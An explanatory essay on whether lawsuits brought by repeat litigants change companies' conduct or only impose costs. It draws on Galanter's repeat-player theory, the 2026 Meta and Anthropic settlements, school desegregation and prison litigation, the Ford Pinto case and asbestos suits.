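# Can lawsuits by repeat litigants change how AI developers behave?

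## Repeat players, and what it means for a lawsuit to change conduct

A repeat player is a party or lawyer who litigates the same kind of case many times and can plan for future cases as well as the present one. In the United States, specialist law firms, state attorneys general, campaign groups and large copyright owners are all repeat players, and all now have suits pending against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Can these suits change how AI developers behave, or do they only cost them money?

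Two settlements from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference between changing a company's future conduct and making it pay for past conduct. In August, a federal judge entered a settlement that requires Meta to cut teenagers off from Instagram and Facebook after two hours a day unless a parent loosens the limit (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). In July, another federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, pays about $3,000 a book for its past use of pirated copies (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

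A conduct change is a lasting change to a product, practice or decision process that would not have happened without the lawsuits. A licensing cost is a payment a company makes for a practice it then continues, with or without a formal licence. Whether a lawsuit produces a conduct change or a licensing cost depends partly on who brings it.

### Galanter's theory

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter asked when litigation can shift advantages from the strong to the weak, starting with the parties rather than the legal rules. He used the term "one-shotters" for people who go to court once, such as after a car crash or in a divorce. They care mainly about the outcome of that case, and their claim is either too large to risk losing or too small to be worth the cost of suing. Repeat players, such as insurance companies and prosecutors' offices, are in court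 every week. They have little at stake in any one case and enough money to plan for the long run.

A repeat player's most obvious advantage is experience. It knows which disputes are coming and can write its contracts accordingly. For example, nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies require at least some customers or workers to take disputes to private arbitration, and 77% of forced arbitration clauses forbid class actions, in which one suit covers many people's claims (Horton, 2025). A repeat player also has specialists on hand, knows the court clerks, and has a reputation for toughness to protect. It can also risk losing individual cases to do better overall. An insurer with a thousand claims can take that risk, while a crash victim with one claim tends to take the safe offer.

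The most important advantage is what Galanter called playing for rules. Courts make law partly by deciding cases, so whoever controls which cases reach a decision has some control over the law. Galanter borrowed an example from Stewart Macaulay's study of car dealers who sued manufacturers under a statute requiring good faith. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would guide every later dispute. Manufacturers settled when the facts favoured the dealer, and fought and appealed when they didn't. The dealers mostly wanted money and took it, so even unbiased judges would see a run of cases that suited the manufacturers.

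Galanter therefore expected companies and government agencies to come out ahead over time, and a new rule in favour of the weak to do little by itself, because somebody has to enforce it. He cited a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court, which found that after tenants gained new legal defences, they raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords still got everything they asked for in 97%.

Galanter's remedy was to organise the one-shotters so that they could act as repeat players. Trade unions do this, as do ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters whose individual claims are tiny, and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. A class action instead makes one case so large that the company can no longer treat it as one gamble among many. A large number of separate claims can work too. Galanter quoted a lawyer for welfare recipients who observed that a welfare department can buy off one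 claimant without changing its policy, but that buying off a thousand amounts to changing it.

### The repeat players who sue

Specialist law firms want fees across a long series of cases, usually a percentage of whatever the client recovers (a contingent fee). Galanter doubted that these firms could fully make up for a company's advantages. A company's lawyer can advise it to settle a case that could set a bad precedent, but a plaintiff's lawyer is not allowed to ask one client to give up a claim for the good of the next.

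Bradt and Rave (2019) argue in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* that multidistrict litigation (MDL) loosens this constraint. In an MDL, a single federal judge handles the pretrial work for similar cases from across the country and appoints a committee of plaintiffs' lawyers to run them. Each client keeps an individual claim and must agree to any settlement, but in practice the committee can make trade-offs across thousands of cases. It can also offer the defendant an end to the whole litigation, which no single plaintiff can do.

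Both sides' lawyers may want that end more than their clients do. Public Citizen's *The role of repeat players in aggregated litigation* reports that Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Margaret Williams found the same attorneys leading proceeding after proceeding and saw "reason to be concerned" that plaintiffs lose out. Burch (2020) examined 13 MDL settlements covering more than 65,000 federal actions and found that each proceeding's leaders included at least one of the five best-connected repeat players. Bradt and Rave accept the risk and call it a paradox, because the freedom to trade cases off against each other makes these lawyers effective for plaintiffs as a group but dangerous to individual plaintiffs. Outside investors also have a stake. The US Chamber of Commerce, which speaks for defendants, complains in the Institute for Legal Reform's *Private Power Public Harm* (2025) that funders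 now back new firms in mass arbitration, and that some retainer agreements let counsel take up to 70% of a claimant's recovery.

State attorneys general have no such clients to consult. They sue in the name of the state and can ask for court orders as well as money. Most are elected. Taxpayers fund their offices, though settlements can replenish their budgets. PPC Land reported that Meta owes the states $75 million for the costs of investigating and suing it, on top of the main payments.

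Campaign groups want a rule or an institution to change, and donors pay for most of the work. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999) point out in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* that some civil rights and consumer statutes also let winning plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees. Galanter noticed that such litigants settle less readily, because they are arguing about who is right.

Large copyright owners are closer to ordinary businesses. They pay lawyers out of revenue and hope to recover the cost through damages or licence fees. A deal that lets the defendant keep copying for a fee can be a complete success for a publisher or record company, while a campaign group that accepted the equivalent deal would have failed by its own standards. A plaintiff's announcement of victory is therefore weak evidence that the defendant's conduct has changed.

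### Does repeat playing matter?

Galanter called his essay speculative, and the evidence since then is mixed. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had shown that being a repeat player matters independently of wealth and power. Repeat players are usually rich, or they are governments, so finding that they win doesn't show whether experience is the reason. Experience without money seems to help little, since habitual criminal defendants know the courts well but do worse than first-timers.

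The best figures Lempert discusses come from Donald Songer and colleagues, who studied the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. The federal government won 51.3% of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 45.5%, businesses 30.8% and individuals 26.1%. That order fits Galanter's argument, but the gap between businesses and individuals is small. Lempert also suggests that governments may do better simply because public lawyers have too many cases and appeal only the strong ones, while private lawyers get paid whether or not the appeal succeeds.

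Later tests have had mixed results. *Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter* (Hamzehzadeh 2010) examined a random sample of 226 employment cases involving Wal-Mart and found support for Galanter's prediction that the company would do better once it became a frequent litigant in the 1990s. But Wal-Mart also became much richer over the same decades, so the result doesn't answer Lempert's objection. *'To Have and Have Not'* (Khan 2015) used historical court records that included each litigant's wealth. It found that repeat players were wealthier, but that wealth made no difference to who won.

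The most encouraging result for plaintiffs comes from *Arbitration Nation*, a study of 40,775 arbitrations filed between 2010 and 2016. Companies and law firms both did better if they arbitrated frequently. In several settings, whether the plaintiff had hired a lawyer with arbitration experience affected the win rate more than any other factor. Galanter's remedy predicts this, although experienced firms may also pick better cases. It is just as uncertain why companies that arbitrate frequently do better. In an abstract that Public Citizen reprinted, Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton note that researchers had not yet investigated whether experience in arbitration explains these companies' wins.

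Lempert's more basic complaint is that win rates may measure the wrong thing. If companies settle the cases they expect to lose, the published decisions make them look stronger than they are. In small claims courts, businesses win nearly all their debt cases but often fail to collect. When one study he cites counted a win only if the business recovered at least half of what it had asked for, the advantage over individuals disappeared.

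On this evidence, Galanter's mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Experienced, well-funded plaintiffs probably do better than inexperienced, poor ones, but win rates provide almost no evidence about whether defendants then behave differently.

### How a civil case runs

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and why the law forbids it. The usual claim after an injury is negligence, meaning that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. In a product case, the plaintiff only has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, and the defect can be in the design.

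The defendant normally responds with a motion to dismiss. To rule on it, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. Many novel claims are dismissed at this stage. Other plaintiffs can copy a claim that survives, so a repeat player may care more about this ruling than about the money in the case.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Plaintiffs may get to read internal emails and test results that no customer would see, but the process is slow and expensive. Afterwards the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence is too weak to need a trial. Grossman and colleagues quote a federal judge, Richard Posner, who said that an hourly worker's discrimination claim is rarely worth enough to pay for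 developing the evidence, while the employer has a strong incentive to spend heavily to discourage the next claimant.

When thousands of people bring similar injury claims over one product, lawyers call it a mass tort. No court can try every claim, so the judge and the lawyers choose a few representative cases for early trials, known as bellwethers. A bellwether verdict binds only the parties to that trial, but both sides use it to estimate what the other claims are worth. The jury may award compensation for the loss and sometimes punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish and deter.

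Most cases settle. A settlement sets no formal precedent, and the defendant usually admits nothing. To get the defendant to do something other than pay, the plaintiffs need either a voluntary promise or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. The Meta settlement was a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. But courts have few staff to check on compliance, and Galanter observed that the parties generally have to do it themselves.

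### When a precaution is worth its cost

A company can also change its conduct with no court order at all, because it expects to pay for the harm it does. Economists put the condition simply. A company that looks only at its own costs takes a precaution costing B only if

B < q × H

where H is the harm that the precaution would avoid and q is the share of that harm the company ends up paying for.

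Suppose a product does $100 million of harm a year, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would prevent all of it. The precaution would leave society $70 million a year better off. But if q is one tenth, the company expects to pay only $10 million a year for the harm, so it will not spend $30 million to prevent it. The lawsuits can fully compensate everyone who sues without changing the product.

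In practice q falls below one because victims may not know what hurt them, may be unable to prove it, may have signed an arbitration clause, or may settle for less to avoid years of waiting. Some firms also can't afford to pay in full.

One solution is to multiply the damages by 1/q, an idea that goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Here the multiplier is ten. The company still pays for only a tenth of the harm, but it pays ten times the damages, so its expected bill is $100 million and the $30 million precaution is worth taking. In general, q × (1/q) × H = H, so the company weighs the cost of care against the whole harm. A larger multiplier could make the company spend too much on precautions. At twenty times the damages, its expected bill would be $200 million, so it would be willing to spend $150 million to prevent $100 million of harm. Punitive damages can serve as a rough multiplier,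 but a jury that wants to punish isn't estimating q, and q is often unknown.

The other solution is to raise q, which repeat players may be able to do. If specialist firms find more of the victims, share the cost of experts and get past the motion to dismiss, q might rise from one tenth to four tenths. The company's expected bill would then be $40 million, and it would buy the precaution even without punitive damages.

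### Prices and sanctions

The formula treats damages as one more business expense, but *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal economist Robert Cooter, distinguishes a price, paid for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, a penalty for doing something it forbids. An extra minute on a parking meter costs a few cents, which is a price, while the minute that exceeds the limit may cost fifty dollars in fines, which is a sanction. Living Economics, summarising Cooter, identifies the difference as this sudden jump in cost where forbidden conduct begins. Most people stay within a reasonable limit, so setting the limit correctly may matter more than setting the exact penalty. A price involves no such limit, and it works well when the cost of complying varies a lot between firms.

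Strict liability looks like a price, since the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Negligence is more like a sanction, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, while one that falls just short owes the full damages. But a company can treat a sanction as a price by multiplying the penalty by the chance of having to pay it and deciding whether the forbidden conduct is still worthwhile.

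A lump sum for past conduct is weaker than either. If the company in the example settles ten years of old claims for $500 million, that money is gone whatever it does next. Next year it still chooses between spending $30 million on the precaution and facing $10 million in expected damages. The settlement affects that choice only if it changes the damages the company expects, for instance because more plaintiffs will now sue or a ruling during the litigation has made their cases easier to win.

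Anthropic's settlement mostly pays for past conduct. It closed the case without setting a precedent for other developers, as The Next Web noted in *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals. The settlement releases only claims over copying up to August 25, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki, so the threat of further suits remains.

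### Four questions for any case

Telling a conduct change from a licensing cost takes more than reading the settlement.

1. Did the practice change? A promise or a new rule isn't enough. The welfare lawyer whom Galanter quoted warned that an agency can replace a forbidden policy with a slightly different one that does the same job. Lempert adds that it can matter a good deal whether the court keeps supervising after the judgment.

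2. Would it have changed anyway? New laws, bad press and cheaper technology also change products. Grossman and colleagues point out that a winner could sometimes have got the same result without suing. The opposite error is just as easy, since a company may make a "voluntary" change because it sees a lawsuit coming.

3. Did rivals change too? If one company takes a costly precaution and its competitors don't, customers may simply move and take the harm with them. The Meta settlement makes an explicit bet on this point: the daily limit for teenagers tightens to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, as the California Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

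4. Did the change last? Court orders expire and auditors go home. Meta's two-hour limit runs for about five years unless its rivals sign up, and after that the company can decide again.

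## 1930s to 1990s: planned court campaigns for social change

In impact litigation, lawyers choose and sequence lawsuits to change a rule or an institution as well as to compensate the plaintiff. The usual model is the campaign against school segregation that began in the 1930s and led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Lawyers for the NAACP and its legal arm, the Legal Defense Fund, were trying to change the law itself, which Galanter calls "playing for rules."

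### From graduate schools to *Brown*

In the 1930s, states could segregate their schools as long as the separate facilities were equal, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). The NAACP's lawyers first demanded the equality that ruling required, rather than asking the Court to overturn it, and they began with graduate schools. Most southern states had no law school or doctoral programme for Black students, so the inequality was easy to prove.

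The lawyers advanced in small steps, according to a history by American RadioWorks. In 1938 the Court ruled that if Missouri offered white residents a legal education in the state, it had to offer Black residents one too. In 1948 it told Oklahoma the same. By 1950 the University of Oklahoma had admitted a Black graduate student, George McLaurin, but made him sit apart from the white students in lecture halls. He had the same teachers and building as they did, so the separation was the only inequality left to argue about, and he won. After that the lawyers could attack segregation itself. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All*, the Legal Defense Fund's own account, describes a shift from seeking equal resources to arguing, with the help of social science research, that segregation harms Black children. In *Brown*, the Court agreed that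 segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

In an ideal campaign of this kind, the lawyers control every case from beginning to end. They pick plaintiffs whose facts are sympathetic and raise exactly the legal point the campaign has reached. They appeal if they lose at trial and expect the other side to appeal if they win. In either case, they hope the appeal leads to a ruling that covers a wider area.

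The NAACP could not fully control who sued, what they asked for or where cases were brought, according to the legal historian Mark Tushnet (2004), in *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education*. Its lawyers could rarely choose from a pool of plaintiffs, because few Black southerners were willing to risk the harassment that came with suing. One potential plaintiff had trouble getting a job, planned to join the army and withdrew. In Prince Edward County, Virginia, the families first wanted a new segregated high school, and the lawyers had to persuade them to seek desegregation instead. The NAACP also could not always choose the court. It wanted to challenge racially restrictive covenants, which barred Black families from buying homes, in California, where it thought its chances were best. Other lawyers took up the issue in Michigan and Missouri first, and Thurgood Marshall, who led the NAACP's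 legal work, had to regain control.

Defendants could also disrupt a planned series of cases by giving in. When Maryland lost the first suit over a segregated university programme, it chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the case set no national precedent. School boards settled some of the early suits over Black teachers' pay. Lawyers for welfare recipients had the same problem in the 1960s, when Mississippi conceded an important case and left them without a precedent to cite in the next one.

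### Rosenberg's challenge

For ten years after *Brown*, almost nothing changed in southern schools. That decade is central to the best-known argument against reform through the courts, made by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg in *The Hollow Hope* (2023, first published in 1991). Rosenberg reports in his article *Tilting at Windmills* (2006) that in the 1963–64 school year, 1.2% of Black children in the eleven states of the old Confederacy went to school with white children (under 0.5% without Texas and Tennessee). By 1972–73, the figure was over 91%.

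Rosenberg credits Congress with most of the change. Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act let the federal government cut off money to programmes that discriminated, and a 1965 education act sent a lot of new money to poor southern school districts. Federal funds rose from between 4.6% and 11.1% of southern states' school budgets in 1963–64 to between 12% and 27.8% by 1971–72. When the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began threatening to withhold the money, districts desegregated.

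Other scholars blame the slow start on the Court's wording. Its second *Brown* decision, in 1955, asked for desegregation "with all deliberate speed" and set no deadline. Rosenberg thinks a deadline would have made no difference. A lawyer for South Carolina had already told the justices that his state would not send white children to Black schools. In 1956, 101 members of Congress signed a declaration attacking *Brown*, and by 1957 southern states had added at least 136 segregation laws and constitutional amendments. Two of the original cases were still in court in 1963.

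But his before-and-after comparison is less conclusive than it looks. By Rosenberg's own dating, southern schools desegregated mostly between 1968 and 1972, when the Supreme Court also began demanding plans that would work immediately and approved the use of buses to mix schools. Southern towns wanted to attract industry, and support for segregation had weakened. The figures can't separate the effect of the threat to funds from the effects of these other changes. They are much better evidence for the narrower claim that a court ruling with nobody willing to enforce it can change very little for a decade. Even that depended on how strong the opposition was. In Washington, D.C., 97% of Black children were in school with white children by 1956–57.

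Rosenberg allows that courts can produce change under some conditions. ProBono India's review of his book, *The Hollow Hope*, lists them: ample legal precedent, support from many members of Congress and from the executive, strong public support or at least weak opposition, and circumstances that favour compliance. School desegregation illustrates the last condition. Districts that refused to desegregate could lose federal money, and a court order gave local politicians an excuse for doing something unpopular.

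The gains were also partly reversed. The share of Black students in the South who attended majority-white schools reached 43.5% in 1988 and fell to 32.7% by 1998, after the Supreme Court made it easier for districts to escape their desegregation orders.

### What a losing case can do

Another political scientist, Michael McCann, replied that Rosenberg was looking for the effects of litigation in the wrong place. McCann's book *Rights at Work* (1994) studied the campaign for pay equity, which asked employers to pay the same for jobs done mostly by women as for comparable jobs done mostly by men. Federal courts had largely rejected the campaign's legal theory by the mid-1980s, but McCann found that unions had used the lawsuits to recruit members, attract publicity and pressure employers in pay talks. In Washington State, a public employees' union won its case in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985,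 but the state still agreed to a settlement that raised women's pay.

This adds to Rosenberg's account, because Washington would be a failure if only court victories counted. It also fits his conditions better than it first appears to, because the suits gave leverage to unions that were already bargaining and would bargain again the following year. Plaintiffs with no organisation behind them could not have used a defeat in the same way.

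Tushnet agrees that *Brown* did not transform southern education, but he has a different objection. He sees the Court as a longtime partner of the national political coalition that supported the New Deal and later the Great Society. If that's right, it makes little sense to ask what the Court achieved alone.

### Prisons under court order

By the early 1980s, at least 43 states and the District of Columbia had one or more prisons under a court order or a consent decree (another name for a consent judgment), according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. By most of Rosenberg's conditions, prisoners' lawsuits should have been hopeless, because prisoners had even less public support than Black schoolchildren.

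The legal scholar Margo Schlanger points out in *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time* (2006) that the lawyers in prison cases, and often the judges, had also worked on desegregation. The early prison cases, in the 1960s, concerned issues such as religious meetings for Black Muslims and segregated prison barber shops. In 1970 a federal court ordered the first wholesale prison reform, in Arkansas. Later orders covered staffing, space per inmate, medical care, food, sanitation, discipline and fire safety, and judges supervised some prisons for years.

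Prison lawsuits could have large effects. In 1979 a court-appointed monitor described inhuman conditions at Georgia State Prison. By the time the case ended in 1985, according to a case study that Schlanger quotes, guards no longer routinely beat, maced and shot inmates, and the prison was providing medical care and education. At Angola, the Louisiana state penitentiary, the inmate journalist Wilbert Rideau wrote in 1979 that rape, once a regular part of life, had become rare. He credited a judge's 1976 order, which had brought in money, staff and electronic equipment. In Kentucky a consent decree led to written policies and staff training across the prison system.

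Many officials complied because they wanted what the orders required. They used the orders to get bigger budgets, limit overcrowding and gain control over their own staff. One jail administrator recalled complaining for decades about interfering judges while asking for more money: "We 'cussed' the federal courts all the way to the bank."

Some of the prisoners' lawyers had hoped the cost of providing decent conditions would lead states to lock up fewer people. Instead, the states paid and kept building prisons, and some critics now argue that the court orders contributed to mass incarceration. The evidence of success is also biased, since most case studies describe unusually large and bitter cases. Observers still disagree about whether the biggest case, in Texas, left inmates better off. But the orders clearly changed daily life in many prisons.

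### How Congress cut the orders back

Opponents of impact litigation had long tried to stop the people who brought it. After *Brown*, Virginia accused the NAACP's lawyers of unethically stirring up lawsuits, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the Constitution protected their work. Opponents had more success attacking the funding for these lawsuits and the court orders that resulted.

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 required judges to end an existing court order when a prison asked, unless they found in writing that a violation of federal rights was continuing and that the order was the narrowest and least intrusive way to correct it. New orders had to pass a similar test even if both sides had agreed to them. The Act also limited the fees that prisoners' lawyers could recover. In 83.3% of prisoners' civil rights cases that ended in 1996, most of which predated the Act, the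 plaintiff had no lawyer. By 2000 the share was 95.6% (Schlanger 2015, *Trends in Prisoner Litigation*).

She also used federal censuses of prisons and jails to track the orders. The table shows the share of inmates in facilities under at least one order.

| | Last census before the Act | First census after | Second census after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prisons | 40% (1995) | 40% (2000) | 22% (2005) |
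| Local jails | 46% (1993) | 32% (1999) | 20% (2006) |

The prison figure for 2005 is too low. No California prison reported an order that year, although all of them were under orders on mental health and medical care, and California's prison system is one of the country's largest. This gap has less effect on Schlanger's count of states with orders covering at least 60% of their prisons or prisoners, which fell from 16 in 1995 to five in 2005, or six if California is included.

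Courts did keep some power. Sullivan recounts in *To Free or Not to Free* that a federal court ordered California to reduce its prison population by 46,000 after the state failed to comply with earlier orders on medical care. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 2011, the first time since 1978 that it had approved a lower court's order on prison or jail crowding, according to Schlanger (2013) in *Plata v. Brown and Realignment*. But a legislature can end a remedy that depends on a judge's continuing authority by limiting that authority.

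### Policies for show

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that organisations responded with measures that a court could see, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Some of these measures had real effects, but in other cases the new office had no authority or managers behaved as before.

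Judges then began to treat the policies as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) documented this practice in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that it became more common over time. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined whether it affected who won in the same sample.

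The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database, and trained law students recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. They counted a judge as having "deferred" if the judge took a policy as a sign of fairness without checking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In one case, the complaints procedure required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court accepted the procedure anyway and ruled for the employer.

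By 1999 judges deferred to employers' policies in more than 35% of trial court opinions, up from between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of all the opinions. With other features of the case held constant, each policy that a judge deferred to was associated with about two thirds lower odds of at least a partial victory. That would reduce a 43% chance to about 20%. The drop was almost as large when the judge had not examined the policy as when the judge had examined it and found it adequate.

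This doesn't prove that deference decides cases, because a judge who already favours the employer may cite the policy to justify the ruling. But a pro-employer bias can't easily explain the pattern, since Krieger and colleagues also found it when comparing opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Whether or not deference decides cases, an employer can reasonably conclude that a policy offers some legal protection even if nobody follows it. When a company responds to a lawsuit by announcing a new safety office, the announcement doesn't show whether the company has changed its conduct or just given itself a legal defence.

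### What an order can do that damages can't

Prisoners also sue for money, which allows a rough comparison between damages and court orders in the same institutions. In the 2012 fiscal year, courts nationwide awarded only about $1 million in damages in prisoners' civil rights cases, with a median of $4,185, according to Schlanger. Those figures leave out settlements, but such small sums give a prison system little financial reason to change. The orders in Georgia and Louisiana, by contrast, required prisons to make changes and stayed in force while they made them.

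A continuing order lets plaintiffs return to court if the first remedy fails, without starting a new case, whereas after a damages judgment the next victim has to sue. California first promised prisoners better medical care, and when that failed, the plaintiffs returned to court and the state had to hold fewer prisoners.

Someone also has to check whether the order is being followed. Georgia's monitor could report on what guards were doing as well as on what the rules said. Judges skipped that check when they deferred to employers' policies. Meta's 2026 settlement provides for an independent auditor, but the parties to most damages settlements have no reason to include one.

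The prison cases may make court orders look more effective than they would be against companies. A warden who lost in court could get a larger budget from taxpayers. A company usually has to pay for a safer product itself and may also lose customers, so its managers have less reason to welcome an order and more reason to comply only on paper.

That makes outside allies more important. The school districts gave way when a federal department could withhold their money, and private employers that sold to the government faced a similar threat. The federal office that policed contractors' hiring could have them barred from government work, and it negotiated agreements with numerical goals and deadlines for hiring and promotion. In the research that Krieger and colleagues review, such agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes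 had little effect.

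## 1965 to today: car and asbestos suits, and attempts to measure deterrence

Most people who sue over a dangerous product ask only for money, which leaves the manufacturer to decide whether a precaution is cheaper than paying damages. The best-known example is Ford, which supposedly did this calculation and chose to pay, though the popular version of the story is partly wrong. Its small car, the Pinto, could catch fire when another car hit it from behind.

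### The Pinto memo

Federal regulation of car safety was new when Ford designed the Pinto. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) had attacked the industry, and Congress passed a safety law the next year. The regulator that followed is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Pinto went on sale in 1970. In 1973, Ford staff wrote a memo comparing the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks, and Mother Jones, in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), printed its arithmetic:

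- Benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million
- Costs: 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 = $137.5 million

On these figures the change costs almost three times as much as it saves. The result depends mainly on the value assigned to each death, and the change would have broken even at about $690,000. The economist W. Kip Viscusi traces the $200,000 figure to typical court awards for a death, which mostly replace lost income (Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*), while other accounts attribute it to NHTSA. Economists now prefer to value a death by what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's figure on that basis was $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices. At that value the benefits would have been more than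 twice the costs. If courts undervalue lives, a company that uses court awards to decide how much to spend on safety will take too few precautions even when every victim sues.

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) blamed Ford's cost-benefit analysis for an eight-year delay in fixing the Pinto. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The analysis, which Ford prepared for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule, was about fires after rollovers, while the Pinto's problem was fires after rear-end collisions. It covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers and did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. It came more than two years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't explain the original design.

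This doesn't clear Ford. In May 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and a car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived. The California Court of Appeal, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), described Ford crash tests in which the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. A shield for the tank would have cost $2.35 a car. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray's. At a 1971 meeting, Ford managers discussed a report on how much the company would save by delaying such fixes.

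The court had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour because they had won at trial. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, concluded from original documents and interviews that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They describe the Pinto as the routine result of separate departments doing their jobs. That would be a problem for deterrence too, because the threat of damages works best when somebody in the company compares the whole harm with the cost of preventing it.

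### The verdict and the recall

In February 1978, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Gray's family received about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure. Journalists sometimes still report the $125 million figure, and the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) complained that a *Los Angeles Times* story had done so.

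After the reduction, the case cost Ford about $6.6 million, before interest and legal fees. Building the $15.30 package into the 1.5 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $23 million. Avoiding this verdict alone would therefore not have justified the expense, but Ford faced more than a hundred lawsuits over rear-end collisions in the Pinto.

Ford announced the recall in June 1978, four months after the verdict, but the recall had several causes. In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked NHTSA to act, citing lawyers' reports of deaths and injuries. NHTSA decided it had too little evidence. In 1977 Grimshaw's side gave the memo to *Mother Jones*, which published an article with a coupon that readers could send to the agency. NHTSA opened an investigation within days of the article and declared the fuel system defective in May 1978. Ford agreed to a "voluntary"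 recall shortly before a formal hearing.

The lawsuits therefore supplied evidence and publicity, but the direct pressure for a recall came from the regulator. Regulation also reached new cars first, because 1977 models already had to pass a federal rear-impact test.

It is less clear how much the recall improved safety. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end crashes between 1970 and mid-1977, while *Mother Jones* had claimed 500 or more. NHTSA did not establish how many of the 27 would have survived without the fire. Later analysis found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of the time.

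### Learning not to write things down

A company that sees a rival punished over an internal memo may improve its products or just stop writing such memos. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi tested how people react to these documents by giving them different versions of a car accident case. People were no less likely to award punitive damages when the company had done a sound cost-benefit analysis. Awards were higher when the company had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, apparently because the larger number gave people a higher starting point for the award.

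General Motors (GM) may have drawn the obvious conclusion. Some of its cars had a faulty ignition switch that could disable the airbags. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014. Viscusi calculates that preventing the 13 deaths GM initially acknowledged would have been worth $118 million, at $9.1 million each. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the figure to $455 million. The maximum federal fine for failing to report the defect was $35 million.

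A GM memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in their reports. It also banned "Corvair-like", after the GM car that Nader had criticised in 1965. Viscusi suspects fear of lawsuits contributed to this culture, though he says nobody has established the link. If he's right, discovery does harm as well as good, because it gives staff a reason to describe a lethal fault as an inconvenience, making it harder for their managers to notice the danger.

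### Asbestos

Asbestos lawsuits cost companies far more than the Pinto did, mostly for exposures decades earlier. The mineral resists heat, so builders and shipyards used it for insulation. Its fibres cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancers including mesothelioma, which affects the lining of the chest or abdomen. Symptoms usually take 20 to 40 years to appear.

Doctors knew that asbestos caused disease by the 1920s. The economist Michelle White writes in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts* that the major producers commissioned research in the 1930s that confirmed the danger, then kept the results secret. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, examined its workers but did not tell them when they had asbestosis. US consumption rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to 750,000 tonnes in 1974.

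The law gave asbestos producers little reason to stop exposing people to it. Their own employees could claim only workers' compensation, an administrative scheme that paid little and had deadlines that had often passed before workers felt ill. People who used the products could sue, but until the 1960s they had to prove negligence. The long delay between exposure and illness also made future claims look cheap. At 5% interest, a company can cover a $1 million claim due in 30 years by setting aside about $231,000 today. The managers who made the decision will probably have retired by then.

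Courts then began to apply strict liability to products, and many states began counting the time limit for suing from the discovery of the disease. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an insulation worker's victory over several manufacturers. It held them jointly and severally liable, so he could collect the full award from any of them.

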